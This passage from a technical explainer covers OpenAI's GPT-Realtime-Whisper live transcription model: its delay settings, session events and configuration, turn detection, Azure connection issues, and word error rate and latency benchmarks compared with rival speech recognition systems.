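The model learns this timing from transcripts with a timestamp for each word. During training, Mistral shifted the text by a different delay each time, from 80 to 2,400 milliseconds. The model received that delay as an extra input, which adjusts the strength of signals inside every layer of the decoder. After training, the same model works at any multiple of 80 milliseconds in that range that a user enters.

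Kyutai had already used random delays of 0.25 to 4 seconds in the same way. Zeghidour and colleagues found that their adjustable model made fewer errors than versions trained for a single fixed delay, and that its actual delay stayed within about 300 milliseconds of the target. The delay did not affect the amount of computation, so one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, could transcribe 400 live streams at any setting. Whisper-Streaming has to rerun Whisper more often to shorten the delay, and its throughput was about a hundred times lower.

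A model like these could offer five delay levels by assigning each a certain number of steps. But delays in milliseconds aren't directly comparable between models, because Kyutai counts the delay from the start of a word and Mistral from the end. If a word lasts 400 milliseconds, a 500-millisecond delay gives Kyutai's model only 100 milliseconds of sound after the word, while a 480-millisecond delay gives Mistral's the full 480. This may partly explain why Kyutai's one-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 12.3% on Mistral's short English tests at 500 milliseconds, compared with 8.5% for Voxtral Realtime at 480. Voxtral Realtime is also more than four times as large.

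### How much accuracy the extra delay buys

Liu and colleagues measured Voxtral Realtime's word error rate at four delays on short and long English recordings and on two multilingual collections, FLEURS and Mozilla Common Voice. The models in the last two rows had access to the complete recording.

| Model and delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime, 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% | 19.22% |
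| Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% | 10.47% |
| Whisper, complete recording | 8.39% | 7.97% | 8.23% | 14.25% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, complete recording | 7.27% | 7.11% | 5.90% | 8.07% |

On short English recordings, Voxtral Realtime made about 1.5 fewer errors per hundred words when its delay was raised from 240 to 480 milliseconds. Raising the delay to 960 milliseconds removed about 0.5 more, and raising it to 2,400 removed only another 0.2. By 960 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime was more accurate than Whisper in all four categories, even though Whisper had the complete recordings.

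In the multilingual tests, the gains continued at longer delays. On Common Voice, going from 960 to 2,400 milliseconds still removed 1.5 errors per hundred words. Waiting also helped more with noisy recordings than with clear ones. On CHiME-4, a collection of noisy recordings, the error rate fell from 18.1% at the shortest delay to 12.2% at the longest, while on clean audiobooks it fell only from 2.5% to 1.8%. A team that tests its captions only on clear English speech could therefore choose a delay that is too short for noisy places or other languages.

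More delay did not always improve accuracy. On SPGISpeech, a collection of financial calls, the error rate rose from 2.0% at 480 milliseconds to 2.4% at 960. The increase is small, but it is a reason to test neighbouring settings instead of assuming the higher one is more accurate.

Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, found a similar curve with a smaller model. They changed Kyutai's design so that the model first estimates whether to wait and predicts text only if it should not wait. It waited at about two-thirds of the steps in English and three-quarters in Japanese. Its error rates fell as the delay grew from 160 to 480 milliseconds, then changed little up to 800. The curve levelled off at a shorter delay than Voxtral Realtime's in the multilingual tests, so the curve's shape is a better guide to other models than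 the exact point where it flattens.

All of these figures use the nominal delay, the number the user enters. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, Zheng (2026) measured the actual wait from the end of each word until Voxtral Realtime had output the whole word. Zheng used eight English test sets, averaged the latency within each recording and then took the median.

| Nominal delay | Median word latency | Latency within which 95% of recordings fell | Word error rate |
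|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s | 1.32 s | 12.67% |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s | 1.23 s | 9.57% |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s | 1.41 s | 8.31% |
| 960 ms | 1.65 s | 1.87 s | 7.77% |

At the lowest setting, the actual wait was nearly ten times the nominal delay. Zheng attributes the difference to pauses in decoding and to the extra tokens the decoder needs before it can finalize a word. This overhead makes very low settings a poor choice. Raising the nominal delay from 80 to 480 milliseconds added only 0.4 seconds to the median wait and removed about a third of the errors.

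Zheng measures latency by how much audio has passed, which excludes computing and network time. The measure also covers only correctly transcribed words, because a missing word has no latency to measure. A model that dropped difficult words could therefore seem fast, so a latency figure should come with an error rate.

The tradeoff also depends on training. Zheng trained the model further, rewarding it for accuracy and for producing words early. At 480 milliseconds, its error rate fell to 7.84% and its median latency to 1.04 seconds. The gain was largest at 80 milliseconds, where the error rate fell from 12.67% to 8.76%. OpenAI's minimal setting could be anywhere between those two extremes, and only a test of GPT-Realtime-Whisper can show where.

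### Waits that the delay setting does not control

A voice assistant can feel slow even at the minimal delay setting because it has to work out whether the person has finished speaking. For GPT-Realtime-Whisper, OpenAI leaves this to the application, which has to commit the audio. The usual method is to wait for a fixed period of silence, which the delay setting does not affect.

*Dissecting User-Perceived Latency of On-Device E2E Speech Recognition* (Shangguan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2021) measured how long this takes for spoken commands on Android phones. With a rule that required 0.9 seconds of silence, the median time from the end of speech to the final result was 1.6 seconds, including about one second to detect that speech had ended. Requiring less silence reduced the wait but increased the number of missing words, because the software sometimes stopped listening too early. The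 phones and models are old now, but any application that waits for 0.9 seconds of silence will still have that delay.

According to Kyutai, no fixed length of silence suits everyone, because people often take long pauses mid-sentence. Its own transcription model also uses the content and intonation of speech to estimate the probability that the speaker has finished.

When Kyutai's software detects the end of speech, the text is still 500 milliseconds behind the audio. The server can process audio at four times the speed of speech, so it finishes the rest in about 125 milliseconds. If OpenAI's servers do something similar after a commit, that would explain why the forum developer's final transcripts took about the same time at every delay level. OpenAI has not confirmed that they do.

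The network adds delay because sound has to reach OpenAI's servers and text has to come back. The forum developer had an unusually short round trip of about 4 milliseconds, but final transcripts still took a median of 527 milliseconds after the commit. Those transcripts came from an earlier OpenAI transcription model, which the post does not name. A mobile connection might add another 100 or 200 milliseconds. An application that sends sound in 200-millisecond chunks also delays the beginning of each chunk by 200 milliseconds.

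Suppose a lower setting halves word latency in the invented timeline, from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds. Someone reading the captions sees every word 0.4 seconds sooner. But the application still commits at 3.9 seconds, and if the service still takes 0.6 seconds to return the final transcript, an assistant that waits for it can't reply any sooner. Its developer would gain more by improving end-of-speech detection.

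### A "yes", an account number and a self-correction

The minimal setting suits a one-word "yes". Only silence follows the word, so a longer delay adds little context. Artificial Analysis (2026) recommends using the first partial transcript for yes-or-no questions, although in its June test GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate across all kinds of speech was 7.5% at the first partial and 5.1% at the final. The risk of an error is acceptable if the answer only advances a menu, but a program about to take a payment should wait for the final transcript.

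A partial transcript of "yes" may also be the beginning of "Yes, but not today." Daily's *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents* warns against sending every piece of text to a language model as it arrives, because the model may answer half a sentence. The forum developer found that the last partial usually matched the final transcript and came 200 to 300 milliseconds sooner, but a program can't identify the last partial until the final arrives. It could start preparing a reply to "yes" and discard that reply if the final is longer.

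For a spelled-out account number, the high delay setting is a sensible starting point, since accuracy matters more than seeing each character immediately. The benefit may be smaller than for an ordinary sentence, because a 7 doesn't help identify the letter before it as B or D in the way that "melts" helps identify the caterer's "ice cream". The extra audio can still help separate numbers, for example by showing whether "twenty" stands alone or begins "twenty-five".

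Committing too early is a bigger danger. Callers tend to pause between groups of digits, so a rule that ends a turn after half a second of silence could split one account number into two turns. When the application has just asked for a number, it should allow a longer silence, whatever the delay setting.

Waiting longer doesn't resolve a speaker's self-correction. In one of Artificial Analysis's test recordings, a caller gives an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C", followed by five digits. At an ordinary pace, more than a second passes between the wrong letter and its replacement, and other callers may notice a mistake only several sentences later. Even a delay long enough to include the correction would not remove the error, because an accurate transcript includes both versions. Medium is a reasonable setting here because the words need to be right, but the highest settings wouldn't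 help with the correction.

Other software has to work out which version the caller meant. *Teaching BERT to Wait* (2022) describes a program that marks abandoned words in a live transcript. The program is a version of BERT, a language model for analysing text, that can judge each word immediately or wait for more of the sentence. Its training penalises both mistakes and unnecessary waiting. With a program like this, captions could show "A A C" immediately and cross it out after "excuse me". An application that looks up accounts should wait until the caller has finished, take the corrected version and read it back for confirmation.

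## How a live transcription session works

The delay setting is one line in a configuration message that the application sends at the start of a session. The rest of the session also runs on short messages. Suppose a caterer dictates orders into a tablet, beginning with "Send the flour to the bakery before noon." Over a WebSocket, one of two ways to connect, the application and OpenAI's servers exchange these events:

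| Step | Sender | Event | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | session.created | Confirms that the session is open |
| 2 | Application | session.update | Chooses the model and other settings |
| 3 | OpenAI | session.updated | Returns the settings now in force |
| 4 | Application | input_audio_buffer.append (many times) | Sends a chunk of sound |
| 5 | OpenAI | delta (many times) | Returns new text |
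| 6 | Application | input_audio_buffer.commit | Marks the end of the turn |
| 7 | OpenAI | input_audio_buffer.committed | Gives the turn an identifier |
| 8 | OpenAI | completed | Returns the final transcript |

Steps 4 and 5 overlap because text comes back while the caterer is still talking. The full names of the delta and completed events begin with "conversation.item.input_audio_transcription". Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice applications, implements this sequence.

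### Opening the connection

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. OpenAI recommends it when the audio passes through the developer's own server, as in a call centre. For audio from a web browser, OpenAI recommends WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls. The browser then sends the audio as a continuous stream, so the application doesn't have to pack it into messages.

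Microsoft's *Use the GPT Realtime API for speech and audio* gives a latency of about 100 milliseconds for WebRTC and 200 for WebSocket, without specifying where the timing starts and stops. But one developer reports in *Implementing gpt-realtime and gpt4-4o-transcribe for a streaming transcription*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that WebSocket was consistently faster for transcription, so a team that can use either should time both.

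A web page should not contain the developer's API key, because any visitor could copy it and run up charges. The developer's server can instead request a client secret, a temporary key for the browser. One developer in the forum thread set these keys to expire after ten minutes.

A Realtime session can last at most 60 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, so an application that captions a two-hour lecture has to reconnect at least once.

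### Conversation sessions and transcription sessions

Many failed connections come from opening the wrong type of session. A conversation session connects the user to a voice model that answers, such as GPT-Realtime-2, while a transcription session only returns text. When an application connects over a WebSocket, the address determines which type opens. The address for a conversation session includes the name of a voice model. The address for a transcription session includes "intent=transcription" instead of a model name, and the application names the transcription model in its configuration message.

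Developers often put the transcription model in the address. *Missing Documentation for WebSocket Realtime Transcription Mode*, another forum post, reports that OpenAI's servers rejected whisper-1 there as unsupported "in realtime mode". Opening a conversation session and then trying to change its type also failed, because the servers do not accept transcription settings in that type of session. According to the post, OpenAI's WebSocket instructions did not mention the intent parameter at the time, though the current transcription guide does.

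A developer in the earlier thread tried to work around the problem by opening a conversation session and telling the voice model to output only the exact words spoken, but after one transcription the model started generating replies. Another developer in the thread solved a similar connection problem by correcting the address and setting the type to "transcription" when requesting the client secret.

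GPT-Realtime-Whisper can also supply a transcript of the user's speech in a conversation session. The voice model works directly from the audio, not from this transcript, so OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide to how the model interpreted the speech. For example, the transcript might contain "flower" even though the voice model correctly ordered flour.

### The configuration message

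This message sets up a transcription session for live captions in English:

```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
  "session": {
    "type": "transcription",
    "audio": {
      "input": {
        "turn_detection": null,
        "format": { "rate": 24000, "type": "audio/pcm" },
        "transcription": {
          "model": "gpt-realtime-whisper",
          "language": "en",
          "delay": "low"
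        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| type (first line) | The message changes the session's settings |
| session | Holds those settings |
| type (inside session) | The session returns text and no spoken replies |
| audio and input | Group the settings for incoming sound |
| turn_detection | "null" turns off automatic detection of the end of speech |
| format | The sound is uncompressed (PCM), with 24,000 samples a second |
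| transcription | Groups the settings for the transcription model |
| model | The model that produces the text |
| language | An optional hint about the language, here English |
| delay | One of the five delay levels, also optional |

Developers can also add noise reduction, which filters the audio before the model processes it. OpenAI offers a "near_field" setting for headsets and other close microphones and a "far_field" setting for laptop and conference-room microphones. The caterer's tablet would probably need "far_field" because it lies on a counter.

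An update changes only the fields it contains, and OpenAI's servers reply with the complete configuration. Checking that reply can catch a setting that did not take effect. The application can send more updates during the session, so it could raise the delay level just before asking a caller for an account number.

### Sending the audio

At 24,000 samples (air-pressure readings) a second and 2 bytes per sample, one channel of sound takes up 48,000 bytes a second, so a 100-millisecond chunk is 4,800 bytes.

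Messages over the WebSocket are text, so the application must convert the bytes to base64, a code that represents every 3 bytes as 4 ordinary characters. The 4,800-byte chunk becomes 6,400 characters. A second of speech is 64,000 characters, which requires an upload speed of about 512 kilobits a second for each speaker. The caterer's sentence lasts about 3.4 seconds, so the application sends it in 34 chunks.

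Larger chunks mean fewer messages but more delay. An example program in OpenAI's current guide uses chunks of 9,600 bytes, or 200 milliseconds of audio. OpenAI allows up to 15 MiB in one append event, which is enough for at least four minutes of speech, but sending chunks that long would lose the benefit of live transcription. OpenAI's servers do not confirm each append, so it is normal to receive no response after sending a chunk.

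The audio's sample rate must also match its label. Some voice activity detectors use 16,000 samples a second, and Pipecat converts such audio to 24,000 before sending it. If an application sent the original samples labelled as 24,000 a second, the model would receive speech at 1.5 times its original speed and pitch.

For phone calls, OpenAI also accepts G.711, the standard telephone format. It uses 8,000 one-byte samples a second, so 100 milliseconds of audio takes 800 bytes. Converting a phone call to PCM would make it six times larger without restoring the detail that the phone line removed.

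### What happens before and after a commit

OpenAI's June 2026 guide to GPT-Realtime-Whisper says near the beginning that text streams back as audio arrives. Later, it says that developers who have turned off automatic turn detection should commit the audio "when you want transcription to begin". These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the second applied to this model, live captions would stay blank until the speaker finished the sentence.

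The first statement is correct for this model. OpenAI's current guide says that the successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe, returns deltas as speech arrives and a final transcript after a commit. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* covers GPT-Realtime-Whisper by name and describes the commit as the way to finish a turn. In the forum thread *Gpt-realtime-whisper rejects turn_detection despite docs showing it as the canonical example*, a developer describes sending audio to GPT-Realtime-Whisper without committing it and receiving deltas but never a completed event.

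The API reference still says that transcription begins with the commit, probably because it describes the events for every transcription model. This is true of some models. *Realtime transcription messages flow is wrong*, a forum post about OpenAI's older models, reports that they start transcribing only after a commit, so someone who talks without pausing gets no text until they stop. GPT-Transcribe also starts only after the commit.

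The caterer's tablet shows "Send the flour" before the application commits the audio. When the application commits, OpenAI's servers turn the buffered audio into an item with its own identifier, empty the buffer and return the final transcript. An application that never commits can still show captions, but if it saves only final transcripts, it will save nothing.

Each delta contains only new text. When a later delta corrects earlier text, the event has no field showing which words it replaces. The safest approach is to append each delta to the line, then replace the whole line when the final transcript arrives. OpenAI tells developers using its translation service not to insert a space after every delta, and this makes sense here too, since "bakery" could arrive as "bak" and "ery".

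### Deciding when a turn has ended

With many other models, OpenAI's servers can determine when to commit. The standard method, server_vad, ends a turn after 500 milliseconds of silence by default. Another method, semantic_vad, also uses the words, so it waits longer if someone trails off with "um".

GPT-Realtime-Whisper supports neither, so developers have to omit the turn_detection field or set it to null. The developer in the forum thread had copied a configuration with server_vad from OpenAI's own guide and received the error "Turn detection is not supported for this transcription model." A reply in the thread confirmed that no other endpoint enables turn detection for the model and suggested gpt-4o-transcribe for developers who need it, but that model is due to shut down in February 2027.

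The application therefore needs its own way to decide when to commit:

- **A button** is the most predictable. If the caterer holds it down while speaking and releases it at the end, the application can commit immediately, with no need to wait for silence.
- **A timer** suits a lecture, where the speaker may talk for an hour. Committing every 20 seconds produces regular final transcripts, but a commit can fall in the middle of a word.
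- **A voice activity detector** suits a phone call or a hands-free assistant. Pipecat runs one on the developer's side and commits when it reports that the user has stopped speaking.

Combining a time threshold with pause detection may work best for long speeches. For example, the application could commit the audio at the first pause after 20 seconds, which would keep each turn short without cutting words in half.

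A speech detector can miss the soft beginning of a word, so an application that sends only detected speech should include a little of the audio before it. OpenAI's server_vad adds 300 milliseconds. The application should also check that the buffer contains audio before committing it, because committing an empty buffer returns an error.

### Transcripts that arrive out of order

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that final transcripts will arrive in the order in which people spoke. Its servers can still be working on one turn when the application commits the next, and the shorter turn may finish first. Suppose the caterer gives the flour order and then quickly adds, "Thanks." The times and identifiers here are invented:

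| Time | Event | Item | Previous item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | The application commits the flour order | | |
| 10.1 s | committed | item_1 | None |
| 10.8 s | The application commits "Thanks." | | |
| 10.9 s | committed | item_2 | item_1 |
| 11.0 s | completed: "Thanks." | item_2 | |
| 11.2 s | completed: "Send the flour to the bakery before noon." | item_1 | |

If the application added each final transcript to the page as it arrived, "Thanks." would come before the order. To prevent this, the application can reserve a line for every committed event and use the previous_item_id field to put the lines in sequence. When a final transcript arrives, its item_id identifies the line to fill.

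If transcription fails, OpenAI's servers send a failed event with the same item_id, so the application can mark that line as missing instead of waiting for its text.

### Confidence, times and speakers

A developer can request log probabilities by adding "item.input_audio_transcription.logprobs" to the "include" list in the session settings. Each one is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. A value of −0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 98%, and −0.51 to about 60%. If "flour" came back with −0.51, the application could underline it for someone to check.

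In its June guide, OpenAI shows this request with GPT-Realtime-Whisper but also tells developers to verify that their model supports it, so it is best to check that the values arrive. A high probability means that the model rated a token as much more likely than the alternatives. The token can still be wrong, especially if a rare surname sounds like a common word.

The delta and completed events do not include word timestamps, but an application can work out when each turn began from the amount of audio sent before it. For example, if the application sent 720,000 bytes of continuous PCM audio before a turn, at 48,000 bytes per second, that turn starts 15 seconds into the recording. This is precise enough to find a passage, but not to highlight words as they play.

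The model also doesn't label speakers. If each person has a separate microphone or phone channel, the application can open a session for each channel and add the names itself. It would have to order the turns by its own clock, since the identifiers in one session are unrelated to those in another.

Separate sessions use up the rate limit faster. A phone call with a session for each side counts twice, so the lowest paid tier, which allows 100 minutes of audio per minute, supports about 50 such calls at once. The four higher tiers allow 350, 650, 1,000 and 1,300 minutes of audio per minute. OpenAI moves accounts to higher tiers automatically as they send more requests and spend more.

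### Connection problems on Microsoft Azure

In May and June 2026, several developers reported trouble using GPT-Realtime-Whisper on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that includes Foundry. Microsoft's documentation, though, says the model connects in the same way as its other realtime models.

Umar (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI* on 12 May that transcription during a spoken conversation worked on OpenAI's platform but not on Azure. A Microsoft moderator replied the next day that Azure's realtime endpoint did not yet offer the model for this purpose, and suggested running a separate speech-to-text connection alongside the conversation.

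In June, Autin (2026), in *Azure OpenAI Realtime API + gpt-realtime-whisper*, described three attempts to open a transcription session, all unsuccessful:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Connect with GPT-Realtime-Whisper as the model in the address | Azure refused the connection because the operation did not work with that model |
| Connect with gpt-realtime-1.5, then switch to transcription | The connection opened, but Azure rejected the switch |
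| Use the older preview version of the service | Azure created a session, then redirected the connection to an address that did not exist |

The first two failures resemble the errors developers got on OpenAI's own platform when they opened the wrong type of session. In the third attempt, the redirected address combined parts of the preview and released formats, which may explain the missing page. None of the three attempts used the released service with "intent=transcription" and no model name, so Autin's report does not show whether that would have worked.

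An AI-generated answer on Microsoft's site advised Autin to open an ordinary conversation session and select the transcription model inside it. On Azure, this requires the deployment name, the name the customer gave their copy of the model. Autin was willing to switch but did not report trying it, and a follow-up question about the preview version got no reply.

*Bug Report*, an OpenAI forum post about a different problem, provides some evidence that the method works. It describes an Azure application, with logs from 1 June, that used GPT-Realtime-2 for the conversation and GPT-Realtime-Whisper for the user's transcript, with the delay set to low. For live transcription, Microsoft now tells developers to open a Realtime API session with the successor model, GPT-Live-Transcribe, and handle the text as it arrives.

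## Word error rates and measured speed

Published word error rates for GPT-Realtime-Whisper range from about 1% to 94% in English alone. Most of that range comes from differences between recordings, since a clear voice in a studio is much easier to transcribe than a voice across a noisy room. The way testers count errors also affects the results.

### How testers calculate word error rate

A tester compares the transcript with a reference, which is a careful human record of the same speech. Software lines up the two texts and finds the smallest number of changes that would make them match. Each change is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). If *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of each, and *N* is the number of words in the reference, then:

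WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Suppose the caterer says, "Send the flour to the bakery before noon," and the transcript is "Send the flower to bakery before noon today." "Flower" is a substitution, the missing "the" is a deletion and "today" is an insertion. The reference has eight words, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Extra words add errors without increasing the reference word count, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

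Most testers first normalise both texts, rewriting them in a common form so that differences in style don't count as errors. Suppose the reference is "I'm sending twenty-five bags" and the transcript is "I am sending 25 bags." A strict comparison finds three errors against the reference's four words, or 75%. If the software first expands "I'm" and writes the number in digits, the texts match and the error rate is zero.

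Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, scored the same transcripts in several ways. In October and November 2026 they streamed recordings to eleven transcription systems, including GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The recordings included 73 English messages that one person had read from a script in a quiet room. For those messages, GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate depended heavily on the scoring:

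| Reference and scoring | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The script, counting capital letters and punctuation | 11.9% |
| The script, ignoring capital letters and punctuation | 8.2% |
| The script, also normalising numbers and removing fillers such as "um" | 7.0% |
| The words the reader actually said, ignoring capital letters and punctuation | 5.0% |

The last figure is lower because the reader sometimes repeated or corrected words. A transcript that includes those words records the speech accurately, but someone dictating an email would have to delete them. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own speech recognition model and has commercial relationships with some of the providers. They did not include a model of their own in the test, and they have published their code, transcripts and English recordings.

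### Artificial Analysis's streaming benchmark

On 1 June 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Whisper, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched AA-WER Streaming, a benchmark of accuracy and latency for voice agents. It uses about eight hours of English audio from three collections:

| Collection | Recordings | Total length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk: speech typical of voice agents | 469, of 8 to 109 seconds | About 250 minutes | 50% |
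| VoxPopuli: European Parliament speeches | 628, of 5 to 38 seconds | About 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22: company earnings calls | 6, of about 14 to 22 minutes | About 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private, so model makers can't train on it. The other two collections are public, and the company corrected mistakes in their reference transcripts. It also normalises text generously, for example by treating "7:00pm" and "7pm" as the same, but it still penalises a model that turns "$50" into "50".

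The test program streams each recording at the speed of speech. Artificial Analysis calculates one error rate for the text up to the first partial transcript after the detected end of speech, and another for the final transcript. The June results included these:

| Model | Error rate at final | Time to final | Error rate at first partial | Time to first partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 0.14 s | 3.7% | 0.13 s |
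| Cartesia Ink-2, with an external detector for the end of speech | 3.7% | 0.09 s | 4.3% | 0.07 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 5.1% | Not given | 7.5% | Not given |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 5.3% | Not given | 9.6% | Not given |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 6.7% | 0.06 s | 6.7% | 0.06 s |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.4% | 0.02 s | 7.4% | 0.02 s |

GPT-Realtime-Whisper was in the middle of this group, with about 1.5 more errors per hundred words than ElevenLabs' model and 2.3 fewer than Deepgram Flux, the fastest model.

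GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first partial and the final transcript, compared with an average of about 0.7 across the models. Artificial Analysis now advises against comparing the two scores directly, because the first partial after the end of speech usually reflects an earlier point in the model's output. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model corrects many wrong words at the last moment. If the partial contains "Send the flour to the bakery before" and the final transcript adds "noon", the partial has one deletion in eight words but no wrong words.

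By a rough calculation that assumes 150 words a minute, losing only the last word of every recording, or of every 30-second piece of an earnings call, would raise the benchmark's error rate by about 1.8 points. Most of the 2.4-point gap could therefore come from text that had not arrived yet. Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime had a larger gap of 4.3 points, which fits Mistral's design of its Voxtral Realtime model to produce text at a set delay behind the audio.

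Artificial Analysis did not report which delay setting it used for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Its policy is to follow each provider's recommended configuration, but OpenAI suggests different delay settings for different uses. According to Lange (2026), in *Independent speech-to-text benchmarks for voice agents*, the June ranking is probably out of date because ElevenLabs has since released Scribe v3 Live and AssemblyAI has replaced its streaming model.

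### How long the final transcript takes

Mansoor and colleagues measured the latency, which the June announcement does not give. They timed how long the final text took to arrive after their program signalled the end of the audio. For GPT-Realtime-Whisper, that signal was the commit, and they left the delay setting at OpenAI's default.

| System | Median wait | Wait within which 90% of sessions finished |
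|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 0.36 s | 0.43 s |
| Whisper Large V3 on the researchers' own deployment | 0.36 s | 0.50 s |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 0.40 s | 0.49 s |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 0.72 s | 1.21 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 0.74 s | 0.83 s |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 0.76 s | 0.86 s |
| whisper-1, which received the whole recording at the end | 1.85 s | 4.11 s |

GPT-Realtime-Whisper took about twice as long as the faster systems, but its slower sessions took only a tenth of a second longer than the median. If the application waits for half a second of silence before committing, the final text arrives about 1.2 seconds after the speaker stops.

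These waits can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's. ElevenLabs' model took 0.40 seconds here and 0.14 in the June benchmark, so the test program, its location and the connection evidently make a large difference. When Mansoor and colleagues repeated their runs, the waits changed by up to 0.32 seconds. That is enough to change the order of systems with similar times, though probably not to make GPT-Realtime-Whisper one of the fastest.

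Opening a new session with GPT-Realtime-Whisper took a median of 1.2 seconds. A dictation program would therefore have to connect before the user presses the button, or store the first words until the session was ready.

Neither test measured GPT-Realtime-Whisper's word latency, which matters most for captions. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) didn't test the model either, but it measured the time to the first partial transcript for the model's successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe. That transcript arrived an average of 2.5 seconds after the audio started, compared with 0.7 seconds for Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime and 2.7 for ElevenLabs' model. A slow first partial doesn't necessarily mean that later words are equally slow.

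### OpenAI's multilingual figures

OpenAI published its own error rates when it introduced the two newer models in July 2026. It tested on Common Voice (Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers) and a set of real-world recordings. It gave the figures for the live models on its developer forum. The Chinese technology site IT之家 includes the figures for whisper-1 and GPT-Transcribe in its account of the announcement, *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026).

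| Model | Common Voice, 22 languages | Real-world recordings, 9 languages |
|---|---|---|
| whisper-1 | 40.37% | 15.21% |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 20.33% | 11.65% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 19.70% | 9.60% |
| GPT-Transcribe | 19.27% | 8.98% |

The forum post uses the name "GPT-Realtime-Whisper-1", which is not in OpenAI's model list. The name almost certainly refers to gpt-realtime-whisper, because OpenAI's migration guide, published the same day, lists that as the model GPT-Live-Transcribe replaces, and OpenAI's specification page shows no other version.

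GPT-Realtime-Whisper made about half as many errors as whisper-1 on Common Voice and 23% fewer on the real-world recordings, even though whisper-1 had the complete recordings. Its successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe, made 3% fewer errors than GPT-Realtime-Whisper on Common Voice but 18% fewer on the real-world recordings. OpenAI says the newer models are better with background noise, short phrases and specialist terms, which may be more common in the real-world set.

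OpenAI calls its measure a "transcription error rate" and does not explain in the announcement how it normalised the text or combined the languages. OpenAI's figure for whisper-1 is much worse than the 14.25% that Mistral reported for Whisper on Common Voice. Mistral may have used a different version of Whisper and different languages, so OpenAI's figures are useful mainly for comparing its four models.

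### Why 5.1% and 20.33% do not conflict

Artificial Analysis tested GPT-Realtime-Whisper only in English, while OpenAI averaged error rates across 22 languages. A model with a 5% error rate in half of those languages and 35.7% in the other half would average about 20.3%, so a model can do well in English and still have a high average error rate.

GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate varied widely by language on Mansoor and colleagues' recordings. It was 3.2% in German, 7.2% in French, 11.8% in Hindi and 55.9% in Emirati Arabic. Each figure comes from only 20 clips, so small differences mean little. Arabic dialects also have no standard spelling, so some of the counted errors may have been acceptable alternatives. But all eleven systems tested had error rates of at least 48% in Emirati Arabic, which suggests that changing providers would not solve the problem.

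Recording conditions can matter as much as language. Tu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report*, a paper on a transcription model from Microsoft Research, tested GPT-Realtime-Whisper on conversations and meetings. Mansoor and colleagues also used two public collections besides their own recordings. EARS contains the same passage read by 107 people in a studio, and VOiCES contains audiobook sentences that researchers played through a loudspeaker in a room. Together with the June benchmark, these tests give a wide range of results for one model in one language:

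| English speech | GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate |
|---|---|
| A well-known passage, read in a studio (EARS) | 1.2% |
| The same passage, whispered (EARS) | 2.1% |
| Audiobook sentences, original recording (VOiCES) | 3.0% |
| AA-WER Streaming | 5.1% |
| Audiobook sentences, distant microphone in a quiet room (VOiCES) | 8.8% |
| Conversations (MLC-Challenge) | 20.7% |
| Meetings, a headset for each person (AMI) | 29.6% |
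| Audiobook sentences, distant microphone with a television on (VOiCES) | 41.2% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone (AMI) | 43.9% |
| Audiobook sentences, distant microphone with several people talking (VOiCES) | 93.6% |

The two AMI rows come from the same meetings, and moving from headsets to one distant microphone added 14 errors per hundred words. The distant-microphone figure may be somewhat too high, because Artificial Analysis dropped that part of AMI from its benchmark due to concerns about the quality of the reference transcripts. At the other end of the table, the EARS passage is so well known that the model may have learned it during training.

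When several people were talking in the background, almost all of GPT-Realtime-Whisper's errors were missing words. Omitting words is safer than transcribing the wrong person, but a caterer dictating in a busy kitchen could get an almost empty transcript. Every system made many errors on these recordings. Zoom Scribe did best, with an error rate of 38.7%. It also did much better with the television, at 10.3%.

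The result was the opposite when the EARS speakers whispered: GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate rose by less than one percentage point, while Zoom Scribe's rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. Users in a library and users in a restaurant could therefore need different models, even if both models score the same on ordinary English.

### Comparisons with rival models

The models also rank differently from one test to another. The table below compares GPT-Realtime-Whisper with its successor and three rivals. A dash means the published results have no figure for that model.

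| Test | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | GPT-Live-Transcribe | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | Deepgram Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
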